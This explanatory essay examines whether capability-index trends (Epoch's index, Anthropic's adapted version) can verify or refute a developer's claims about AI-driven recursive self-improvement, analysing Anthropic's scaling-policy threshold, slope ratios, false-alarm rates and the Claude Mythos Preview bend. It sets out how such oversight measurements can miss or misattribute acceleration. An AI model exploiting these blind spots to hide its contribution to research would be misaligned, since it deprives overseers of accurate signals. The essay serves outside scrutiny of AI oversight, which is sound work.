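# Can capability trends verify a developer's claim that its AI shows no recursive self-improvement?

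## What developers claim, and the terms needed to test it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. The companies that build the most advanced models now use them in their own research, and some publish assessments of how much this speeds up the development of the next generation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its assessment partly on a trend line. It plots its models' scores on a broad measure of capability against time, looks for a bend in the line, and then considers whether people or AI systems caused it.

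Anthropic acknowledges that AI contributes to its research. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* (November 2026), the company disclosed in September that Claude led 26 percent of certain research tasks for future models, up from less than 1 percent a few months earlier. For most of 2026, Anthropic denied a narrower claim, that AI had doubled the pace at which its models improve. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, acknowledged gains above the earlier trend but credited them to human research. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 placed the new model on the expected trendline and well below the level of Anthropic's human engineers.

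Anthropic's position shifted in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it filed an amended prospectus, its document for prospective investors, warning that it might soon reach the doubling. It had not yet judged that any current model met the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch story. Eight days later it filed a second amendment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new passage, in which Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on observations of current models. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before that filing, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, and called the assessment uncertain.

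Zinner considers the two statements compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. That seems right. Anthropic still maintains its denial for the models it has observed, but no longer for those it expects. The two statements call for different evidence. Existing scores can count for or against a claim about present models, but a claim about models that nobody has built rests on a forecast. A past trend can make that forecast more or less believable without confirming it. One reason to want an outside check on either judgment is that, as UA.News reported, the company conceded in the filing that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration promptly and might miss one again.

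### Three senses of recursive self-improvement

In the weakest sense, recursive self-improvement means any contribution of AI to AI research, such as writing training code, proposing an experiment, or producing training material. Anthropic disclosed in Claude Mythos Preview's card that it trained the model partly on synthetic data from other models, so the weak sense applied regardless of the capability trend.

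A much stronger sense is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and compute (the processing power used to train and run models) stop growing. Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next, and economists have a formal condition for it. The other strong sense is full automation, in which AI systems do all the research work. Anthropic used a similar sense in its November filing. KultureGeek reported that the company described autonomous recursive self-improvement as a system that could repeatedly design, train and improve its own successors, and said it had not got that far.

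Each of the two strong senses implies the weak one, but not the reverse. A developer may let AI write most of its code and still consistently deny that its progress is self-sustaining, because growth in staff and compute may account for the pace. Neither strong sense implies the other. AI systems could take over every research job and still advance at a steady rate if a shortage of chips limited their experiments. A mixed team of people and AI systems could also make faster progress every year without any of the people leaving, so denying full automation does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

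Press coverage of the November filings shows confusion over these senses. UA.News defined recursive self-improvement as AI helping to build later systems so effectively that capabilities sharply accelerate, which is nearly the same as Anthropic's threshold. A Romanian report, Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same events, saying there was no evidence that Anthropic had built a system capable of autonomous self-improvement. Both can be correct, since the first concerns an acceleration in capabilities and the second an autonomous system.

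Anthropic's claim concerns a doubling of the pace of progress, which is a matter of degree and doesn't exactly match any of the three senses. Doubling the pace takes far more than some contribution from AI. But the pace could double once and then stay constant, with people still in charge of the work.

### Anthropic's threshold

The exact wording of the claim comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy includes an automated-research threshold, the level at which AI's effect on AI research calls for stronger safeguards. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists two conditions, either of which meets the threshold.

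Anthropic would consider the threshold met in one way if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The models would only have to be capable of this, so the condition could hold even if the company dismissed no one.

The other route is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic sets two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has actually seen without them over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more compute or a general gain in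 productivity, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's round-number example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithmic efficiency also improves threefold, meaning a developer needs a third as much training compute to reach a given capability. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Such gains multiply, so two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and one year at double the rate of progress would have to bring about the same. An 18-fold gain, twice the normal ninefold, would be worth only about 1.3 normal years.

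The word "expect" in these conditions means that a forecast alone can satisfy the pace condition, which is how Anthropic could declare the threshold met in November without having seen a doubling. The word "plausible" means that the threshold can apply without proof that AI caused a doubling, so a lack of proof is not enough for a denial. To deny that it has taken the acceleration route, Anthropic has to hold that the pace has not doubled and will not soon, or that automation is not a plausible major cause.

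Anthropic has changed the wording twice in 2026, each time ruling out an interpretation that would have made the threshold easier to reach. Version 3.0, from February, referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean twice the progress in capabilities or only twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained on its policy updates page that version 3.1, from April, refers to progress in capabilities. The difference is large, because twice the research effort does not necessarily yield twice the progress.

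In the July revision, Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which AI progress is constant or slowing but would be dramatically slower without advanced AI tools. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that this would not cross the threshold, because whatever is slowing progress might keep cancelling the help from AI, and the trend could continue. The company added that it means the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that this had proven difficult to put into measurable terms.

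The reasoning is defensible if the worry is a runaway process. It also allows Anthropic to report truthfully that it has not met the threshold through the acceleration route even if AI is responsible for half or more of its progress. A report of "threshold not met" therefore does not show that AI is not speeding up the company's research.

Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI analyse the logs, fund ambitious security research, systematically assess its models' behaviour, and publish reports on all this, reviewed by at least one outside party. It commits to delaying development only under certain conditions, such as having clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic also writes and revises the threshold and decides whether it has been reached, which is a further reason to ask what an outsider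 could establish independently.

### System cards, indices and slopes

Most of the evidence on the threshold appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models to give test results and risk judgments. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, which cover all its models and safeguards together. Anthropic explains that a system card covers one new model and how that model changes the overall assessment.

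The trend in these cards comes from a capability index, which gives each model one score estimated from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The index uses a statistical method that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A simple average would not work because developers do not run every model on every benchmark, and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anthropic adapted for internal use as the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The method can be reproduced from public benchmark scores, but the AECI includes many benchmarks that are not public, and Anthropic warns that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

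A frontier point is a model that scored higher than every earlier model in the series when it appeared. Anthropic fits its trend to frontier points only, so that a small, cheap model does not look like a step backwards. The slope ratio is then the index's rate of rise after a chosen date divided by its rate before that date. An imaginary developer with five models will serve as an example:

| Model | Released | Index score | Frontier point? |
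|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 100 | Yes |
| B | January 2025 | 110 | Yes |
| C | July 2025 | 108 | No, below B |
| D | January 2026 | 120 | Yes |
| E | July 2026 | 130 | Yes |

If the release of model D is the dividing date, the frontier rose 20 points in the two years before it, or 10 points a year, and 10 points in the half year after it, or 20 points a year. The slope ratio is 20 ÷ 10 = 2. With the same scores but model B's release as the dividing date, the frontier rose from 110 to 130 in the year and a half after it, about 13.3 points a year, and the ratio falls to 1.3. Anthropic fits straight lines through the points instead of joining the ends, and it repeats the calculation using the release dates of the three models before the newest one as dividing dates.

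A slope ratio of 2 is equivalent to the doubling in the policy only if a point on the index stands for the same amount of progress at 120 as at 100. The earlier part of the trend is a fair baseline only if AI was not yet contributing much to research, and the scores don't show whether that was true.

### Three questions for every case

Three questions apply to each case where a developer made such a claim or someone measured or reviewed it. Did the pace of progress change? What caused any change? What would the pace have been without AI?

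A trend line is direct evidence only of whether the pace of capability gains changed. With enough models and a sound index, an outsider can test for a change using published scores alone. But there are few frontier models and each score is an estimate, so a real change may be hard to distinguish from noise.

The same bend in capability scores could come from a new training method that a person thought of, a larger computing budget, a wave of hiring, or a model that runs its own experiments. For this reason, Anthropic wrote in April that it cares about AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a rise in pace that would not have happened without AI doing research work. It also wrote that headcount, tooling or compute would set off a threshold based only on overall pace. Telling these causes apart requires the company's internal records of who had an idea, who carried it out, and how staff and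 compute grew over the same months.

The pace without AI is even harder to establish, because no one can observe the same company in the same year without its AI tools. Anthropic argued in the April card that if it detects no overall acceleration, it can be reasonably sure that no AI-driven acceleration is present. Its own July changelog contains a counterexample. If research would otherwise have slowed because the easier ideas had run out, AI could be making up the whole shortfall while the trend stays straight. A straight trend is fair evidence against the doubling that Anthropic's policy describes, but using it as evidence that AI is adding little requires assuming that progress would have kept the same pace without AI.

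## The 2024 rise in Epoch's capability index: how well a change of pace can be detected

We need a reliable way to detect a change of pace before we can argue about its cause. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good test case because its data are public, its frontier rose almost twice as fast after early 2024 as before, and its designers measured how often their method finds an acceleration in data that contain none. Any weaknesses in the method probably affect Anthropic's adapted version too.

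### From benchmark scores to a single scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. Their problem was that most benchmarks stop separating strong models within a few years, and often within months, because every new model scores near the top. No single test therefore covers a long period. Their solution treats each benchmark score as the result of a contest between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

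score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The slope is high if the tasks are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short stretch of the scale, and low if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

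The formula has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fix both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula then predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, a small difference for two models released more than two years apart. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the same gap in capability gives predicted scores of 3% and 65%.

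A computer estimates C, D and α together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models share benchmarks with each of them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself and took the other scores from outside sources, which don't always test different models in the same way.

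The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the method doesn't build in a rising trend, but the frontier still rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one original unit worth roughly 24 points. A ratio of slopes is meaningful only if a ten-point difference means the same at 100 as at 140. In theory it should, and some evidence supports this. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates closely track the logarithm of the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

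A single number can hide differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so the mix of benchmarks affects where a developer's models land. When the researchers repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated pace of the frontier mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also checked whether models did better on the benchmarks that developers report in public, which would suggest training for the test. The difference was 0.12 units, about a fifth of a year's progress, and chance could explain it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object more generally that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what capability is. Epoch's theory is that one quantity lies behind all the scores. That simplification is workable for a long trend, but a change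 of pace in this quantity may not appear in every skill.

### The bend of April 2024

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier models, with the date where the lines meet chosen to give the best fit. That date was April 2024. The frontier rose 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for an acceleration. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to the middle of 2024.

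Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit again had a break in April 2024, this time on the 8th, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. Ho and colleagues report that METR's researchers found signs that the horizon's doubling time had shortened from seven months to four. Epoch AI estimated a smaller change and a later date.

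| Series and analysis | Break | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index, Ho and colleagues, data from 2023 on | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Capability index, Epoch AI, data from December 2021 on | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Time horizon, METR's researchers | 2024 | doubles in 7 months | doubles in 4 months | 1.75 |
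| Time horizon, Epoch AI | October 2024 | not given | not given | 1.4 |

The agreement among the four measurements is reassuring, but they are not independent, because all are based on largely the same models and two use the same index.

The point estimates of the bend's size are very uncertain. Epoch AI randomly resampled its dataset many times and refitted the lines, which gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio. So with twenty months of data after the break, progress might have been anywhere from about a third faster to about three times as fast as before. Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling, and this range is too wide to tell whether one occurred. The evidence that the pace changed at all is stronger. A bent line fits well enough to justify its extra complexity, and it beat a single straight line in 80 to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the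 test penalised complexity.

The interval is wide partly because the earlier pace is estimated from few models. The fit uses only the 17 frontier models in Epoch AI's table. Six came out before the break, four of them between December 2021 and March 2022. In the following 23 months only one model, GPT-4, set a record. Its score is also uncertain, with an interval from about 115 to 133, more than twice a year's progress at the old pace. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not change its conclusions much, but doing so leaves even fewer points before the break.

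There may also have been no sharp break. Epoch AI's broader study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted the performance of later models. Three of the measures showed acceleration: Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description was a pair of lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for other models, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. If progress sped up gradually, a method that looks for one break would still produce a date, but that date would mean little.

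The fourth measure in that study, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so it could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The faster pace of 2024 may therefore not extend to AI capabilities in general.

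### Why reasoning models get the credit

The usual explanation for the bend is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Ho and colleagues note that every model to set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that a forecast made just before the first reasoning models appeared would have underestimated progress over the following year. Epoch AI has since estimated that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

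This is mainly an argument from timing, and the dates do not quite match. Taken literally, the fit puts the speed-up on 8 April 2024, five months before its supposed cause, the first reasoning model, was released. Even the late end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break, 19 August, is more than three weeks before the release.

The mismatch matters less than it seems to, because the method can date a change too early. Epoch AI's two lines have to meet, so they allow a change in slope but not a sudden jump in scores. Suppose scores rose at the old pace of 8.3 points a year until 12 September, then jumped by three points and continued rising at 15.5 points a year. The lines would still cross in early April. Such a jump is plausible, since the best description in Epoch AI's broader study also includes one.

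A misdated score may also have made the estimated date of the break earlier. In the table used for the April estimate, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro sets a record of 132.3 in May 2024. A later Epoch AI table lists two versions of that model, one from May with 127.2 points, which set no record, and one from September with 132.7. If the 132.3 belonged to the September version, one of the 17 data points was dated four months too early, in the period where the method was searching for a break.

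There is also some evidence for the jump that does not depend on timing. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its model V3. In Epoch AI's later table, V3 has 133.1 points and R1, released less than a month afterwards, has 139.7. Reasoning training apparently added almost half a year's progress to the same underlying model. This supports a one-off gain, but it doesn't explain why scores went on rising faster for the next two years.

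The best score among models without reasoning rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of about 11 points in one year. The average of 6 points a year is lower because it also covers the preceding year, when the record barely moved. Something besides reasoning may already have been speeding up progress. Or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that other developers spent a year catching up, and the apparent acceleration is partly the end of that pause. Epoch AI warns that reasoning models arrived together with other changes, including more computing power spent on each answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

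None of these analyses attributes the bend to AI systems, and none tests whether AI contributed to it. The cause matters because the baseline for Anthropic's threshold depends on it. If Epoch's 8.3 points a year represents the 2018–2024 pace in version 3.0 of the policy, a doubling means about 17 points a year, which is close to the 15.5 points a year after the break. Under the current version, if people caused the faster pace since 2024, that pace becomes the baseline, and a doubling means about 31 points a year. Anthropic does not use Epoch's figures for this decision, but with any index that has a similar bend, an outsider who cannot tell what caused the last acceleration does not know how large the next one must be to meet the threshold.

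### How often the method finds a bend that is not there

The historical data contain only one clear candidate for an acceleration, too few to show how reliable the method is. Ho and colleagues therefore also tested it on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. Simulated capabilities rise at a steady rate until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout. The researchers add random noise and give each simulated model only some of the benchmarks. They then estimate capabilities from the scores alone, fit two lines to the frontier models, and count an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the lines' slopes passes a set threshold.

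The tests varied the noise from half to four times a baseline level and had either all the models accelerate or only a quarter of them. With baseline noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, with detection taking about four times as long on average at the highest level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the method detected a fourfold rise only slightly sooner than a doubling or an eightfold rise.

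Detecting a change within two or three months may be optimistic for real data. The simulated settings listed in the appendix have 40 to 120 models a year, whereas Epoch AI's analysis of the actual trend had 149 models over four years, or about 37 a year. A single developer releases far fewer. A firm cutoff is also hard to use, as the 2024 change shows. Its ratio of 1.95 fell below the threshold of 2, although the pace had nearly doubled. If the true ratio were exactly 2, and errors in either direction were equally likely, a detector with that threshold would miss the change about half the time.

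The researchers then ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration. It reported one in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14 to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period covered. This is probably partly because the method sets the break date from the data. A run of strong releases can look like a change of pace, and the method can place the break just before the luckiest run. Ho and colleagues conclude that the method can flag a possible acceleration for further study, but that its result is not proof.

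Readers cannot look up the false-alarm rate for a situation like Anthropic's, with one company and a handful of frontier models. A footnote refers readers to the appendix for a detailed analysis, but the appendix only explains how the researchers generated their data. It does not break the rate down by noise level or length of period. It also uses some different settings from the main text, with accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and with 10% of models accelerating in the narrow case.

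### What an alarm is worth

How much an alarm should change someone's mind depends on the false-alarm rate, how often the method detects a real acceleration, and how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Ho and colleagues report how quickly the method detects a real acceleration, but not what share of real accelerations it eventually detects. The following example assumes that it detects 90%.

If progress accelerated in 100 of 1,000 periods, a prior chance of 10%, the method would raise an alarm in 90 of those 100 and miss the other 10. In the 900 periods without an acceleration, a false-alarm rate of 38% would produce 342 alarms, leaving 558 periods without one. Of the 432 alarms in total, 90 would be real, or about 21%. Of the 568 periods without an alarm, 10 would contain an acceleration, or about 2%.

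If an acceleration was as likely as not beforehand, the same calculation gives higher figures:

| Chance of an acceleration beforehand | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 2% |
| 50% | 70% | 14% |

In both rows, the absence of an alarm changes the odds more than an alarm does. An alarm is 2.4 times as likely with a real acceleration as without one (0.90 ÷ 0.38), while no alarm is about six times as likely without an acceleration as with one (0.62 ÷ 0.10). The trend is therefore better for ruling out a large acceleration than for confirming one. A straight line is real evidence for a developer that denies a doubling, but a bend alone is not enough to show that progress has accelerated.

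The strength of that denial depends heavily on the assumed 90% detection rate. If the method caught only half of all real accelerations, finding none would lower a prior chance of 10% to just 8%, and a prior chance of 50% to 45%. The false-alarm rate matters much less here. With a 10% prior and a 90% detection rate, finding no acceleration leaves a chance of about 1 to 2% for any false-alarm rate from 14 to 54%. The simulations do not supply the detection rate, which is the figure an outsider most needs to judge a denial.

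Detection also takes time. If the pace doubled last week, the change has added almost nothing to the scores, so the method has practically no chance of finding it. A straight line up to the latest release is therefore good evidence about the pace a year ago but very little evidence about the past month.

### The index in 2026

According to Epoch AI, the frontier of its index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models. The highest score in its table, which runs into August 2026, is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. The record in mid-December was 155.1, so the frontier rose 7.4 points in half a year, or about 15 a year. That is close to the average since September 2024 and shows no sign that the pace had doubled a second time by June, though a doubling that began in May or June could easily have gone unnoticed.

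Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists a newer frontier score of 174. This score may not be comparable with the June record, because Epoch AI re-estimates every model whenever new results come in, so older scores can shift. Globaia has GPT-4 at 122, for example, while Epoch AI's table has it at 126. If the 174 and the June record did come from the same fit, the difference of more than 11 points would equal about ten months of progress at the recent pace, made in a much shorter time. An outsider would need all the scores from a single edition of the index, and probably several more frontier models, before treating the jump even as a warning sign.

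## Claude Mythos Preview: a faster trend credited to human research

Epoch AI's public frontier showed no new upward bend by June 2026, but Anthropic had already found one in its own version of the index. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The system card reported that Anthropic's capability trajectory had bent upward in the period leading up to this model. Anthropic attributed this to specific advances by human researchers and denied that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

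The trend test was new. In earlier cards, Anthropic had relied on automated research tasks, such as making code run faster or speeding up the training of a language model. A model that failed them was unlikely to be transforming AI research, so failure supported a claim that it was not. Mythos Preview passed every mark set at four or eight hours of expert work, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. The tasks could no longer show that Anthropic's models fell short of the threshold, so the company had only the trend and its staff's judgment to rely on.

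### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic built its index, the AECI, by starting from Epoch AI's code and fitting the same kind of formula to a larger collection of scores. The data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic fitted all the data together to put internal and public tests on one scale of difficulty, but few benchmarks and few models appear in both the public and internal data, so the two sets are only weakly linked. This matters most for comparisons with other companies' models. It should matter less for the slope ratio, which compares Anthropic's models with one another, because those presumably took many of the same internal tests.

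Users can adjust how long a Claude model thinks before it answers, and Anthropic scored each setting as a separate model. For the trend, it kept only the best setting of each frontier model. Anthropic later counted eight of these models up to Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model before Mythos Preview, which was the ninth. Epoch AI had 17 such data points for the whole industry.

Ho and colleagues had let the data choose the date of the break. Anthropic instead placed it in turn at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the slope ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, gives the slopes behind the two ends of this range:

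| Dividing model | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The third ratio lies somewhere in between. Choosing the dates by a rule avoids the false alarms that come from searching for the date that makes the bend look largest. But the rule keeps the later stretch very short. When Opus 4.6 is the dividing model, the "after" slope depends on Mythos Preview alone.

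A doubling falls within the range, near its lower end. Anthropic therefore could not use the trend to determine whether its pace had doubled, and had to base its denial on what caused the bend.

### Weak points in the measurement

Anthropic acknowledges that it has few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview. Most benchmarks in the index are below the model's level. Even a large gain in capability raises the score on an easy test only slightly, as with WinoGrande for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a few faulty questions could hide that increase.

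Anthropic is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, writing that a different but reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the mix of tests that its staff already track, and it concedes that this is itself a form of selection. People tend to track the skills they are working on, so the index probably favours the skills Anthropic is trying to improve.

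Anthropic estimated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview are large, even though they reflect only the effect of leaving out some of Anthropic's chosen benchmarks and don't account for benchmarks it never included.

Anthropic also checked the slope ratio by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It reports in its description of the method that these checks confirmed the ratio's "relative stability", but writes in the conclusion to the same chapter that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both statements can be true if the line always bent upward but by very different amounts. Whether the trend meets a threshold defined as a doubling depends on how much it bent.

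Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. If so, the latest bend would mean little. The card describes this test but doesn't give its result, and outsiders can't repeat it without the internal scores. Publishing the slope ratio for each earlier model at its release date would settle the question without revealing research secrets.

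Scores for older models can also change later. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws in real software, Anthropic's April card lists Opus 4.6 at 67% and Mythos Preview at 83%. Later that month, the company published a card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that card, lists Opus 4.6 at 74% and Mythos Preview still at 83%. The gap shrank from 16 points to 9, presumably because Anthropic had changed how it ran the older model. If developers test their newest model more carefully than older ones, a trend line will bend upward at the end for that reason alone.

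### How far ahead the model was

Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and conceded that it trailed Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 card, as quoted by readers in online discussions of the jump, Anthropic fitted a single line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it. Anthropic considers Opus 4.7, at about 1.0 point above the line, to be within the error bars of the old trend.

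Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, or about five months. On the old trend, Anthropic would have reached Mythos Preview's score in September.

The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests a much larger jump. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. The blogger read scores of about 153 and 161 for the two models off Anthropic's chart, and at the old pace that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. The title's figure comes instead from multiplying two months by the slope ratio of 4.28, which gives 8.6 months. The blogger noticed the discrepancy and suspected a misreading of the chart. The fitted line may also be responsible, because it need not pass through Opus 4.6's score. It rises 67.4 points a year, or about 11 points in two months, which is three more than the chart seems to show.

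The five-month figure also measures something slightly different. It counts only the lead over the old trend, while the blogger counts all progress since Opus 4.6, including the two months' worth that the old trend would have brought anyway. Put on the same footing, the estimates are closer together:

| Calculation | Progress made in two months | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Eight points, at 15.7 a year | 6.1 months | 4.1 months |
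| 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 a year | 7.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Slope ratio of 4.28 | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |

The middle row is probably the best, since it uses Anthropic's own scores and does not depend on a line through a single model. All three rows show a real lead, but the pace calculated from that lead depends heavily on the announcement date. On the Opus 4.7 card's figures, Mythos Preview scored about 8.1 points above where the old line stood on 5 February. Gaining that much in 61 days is a pace of 48 points a year, about 3.6 times the old one. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the pace would have been 24 points a year and the ratio 1.8, which is less than a doubling.

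Anthropic partly chose the announcement date. Its staff had used an early version of the model since 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review that the company had never required before. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models. If so, its date may not be comparable with theirs.

### What the interviews can establish

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not caused a doubling. It considered the most direct evidence to be interviews with the people behind the advances, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the older, weaker AI models then available. Anthropic admits that this is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research details are sensitive.

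The account fits the known dates. Mythos Preview could not have helped with research that Anthropic finished before the model existed, and Opus 4.6 came out less than three weeks before Mythos Preview's first internal use. Outsiders can check little else. The card does not give the number of people interviewed, the questions, or what counted as "significant" help. It is also unclear whether the training data that other models generated for Mythos Preview would count.

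Researchers can also answer honestly and still leave out much of what AI did. Suppose a scientist has an idea for a better training method, and a Claude model writes the code for fifty experiments that show it works. The scientist would rightly say the idea came from a human. But without the model, those experiments might have taken months longer, and the advance would have gone into a later system. The threshold concerns pace, so the time saved matters as much as whose idea it was.

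Anthropic also attributes "the gains we can identify" to human research without estimating how much of the jump those gains make up. The known advances might account for five of the 5.8 points, which would leave little for AI to explain, or for only two, which would leave most of the jump without a known cause. Anthropic could estimate the share by training smaller models with and without each advance, then publish it as a percentage without describing the methods.

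A reviewer with access to the company could compare the interviews with dated research proposals, code histories and logs of AI sessions. Logs in which a model suggested the decisive change, or picked it from many candidates, would count strongly against Anthropic's account. So would a series of further jumps that nobody could attribute to a human advance. Anthropic writes that it gave external reviewers more detail and refers readers to its section on outside testing. That section covers tests of the model by METR, Epoch AI and others, but includes no reviewer's opinion on who or what caused the bend.

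### The argument from timing and the claims that shrank

The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever went into building it. Any help from AI came from earlier models, and nobody had yet observed how Mythos Preview would affect the development of its successors. Anthropic therefore argues that even if AI had caused the trend to speed up, this would be evidence about an earlier model rather than the one being assessed.

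This is correct about Mythos Preview, but it doesn't rule out AI as the cause of the bend. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had doubled the company's pace, weaker models would already have met Anthropic's threshold, and Anthropic would have to explain why a stronger one did not.

The argument also weakens denials based on a straight trend line. System cards are usually about the newest model, and a backward-looking trend can't show whether that model is contributing to recursive self-improvement.

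Outsiders can test the timing argument more easily than the interviews, because if it is right, any effect of Mythos Preview will show in later models' scores. Opus 4.7 was the first chance to look, but it came too soon. Staff had worked with Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, and some of that model's training had probably taken place before those weeks began. Several successors scoring further and further above the old trend line would be better evidence of an effect, although the scores still wouldn't show what caused the rise.

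In the first weeks of internal use, some employees claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than people first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was less clear who deserved the credit once the company had reconstructed the sequence of events.

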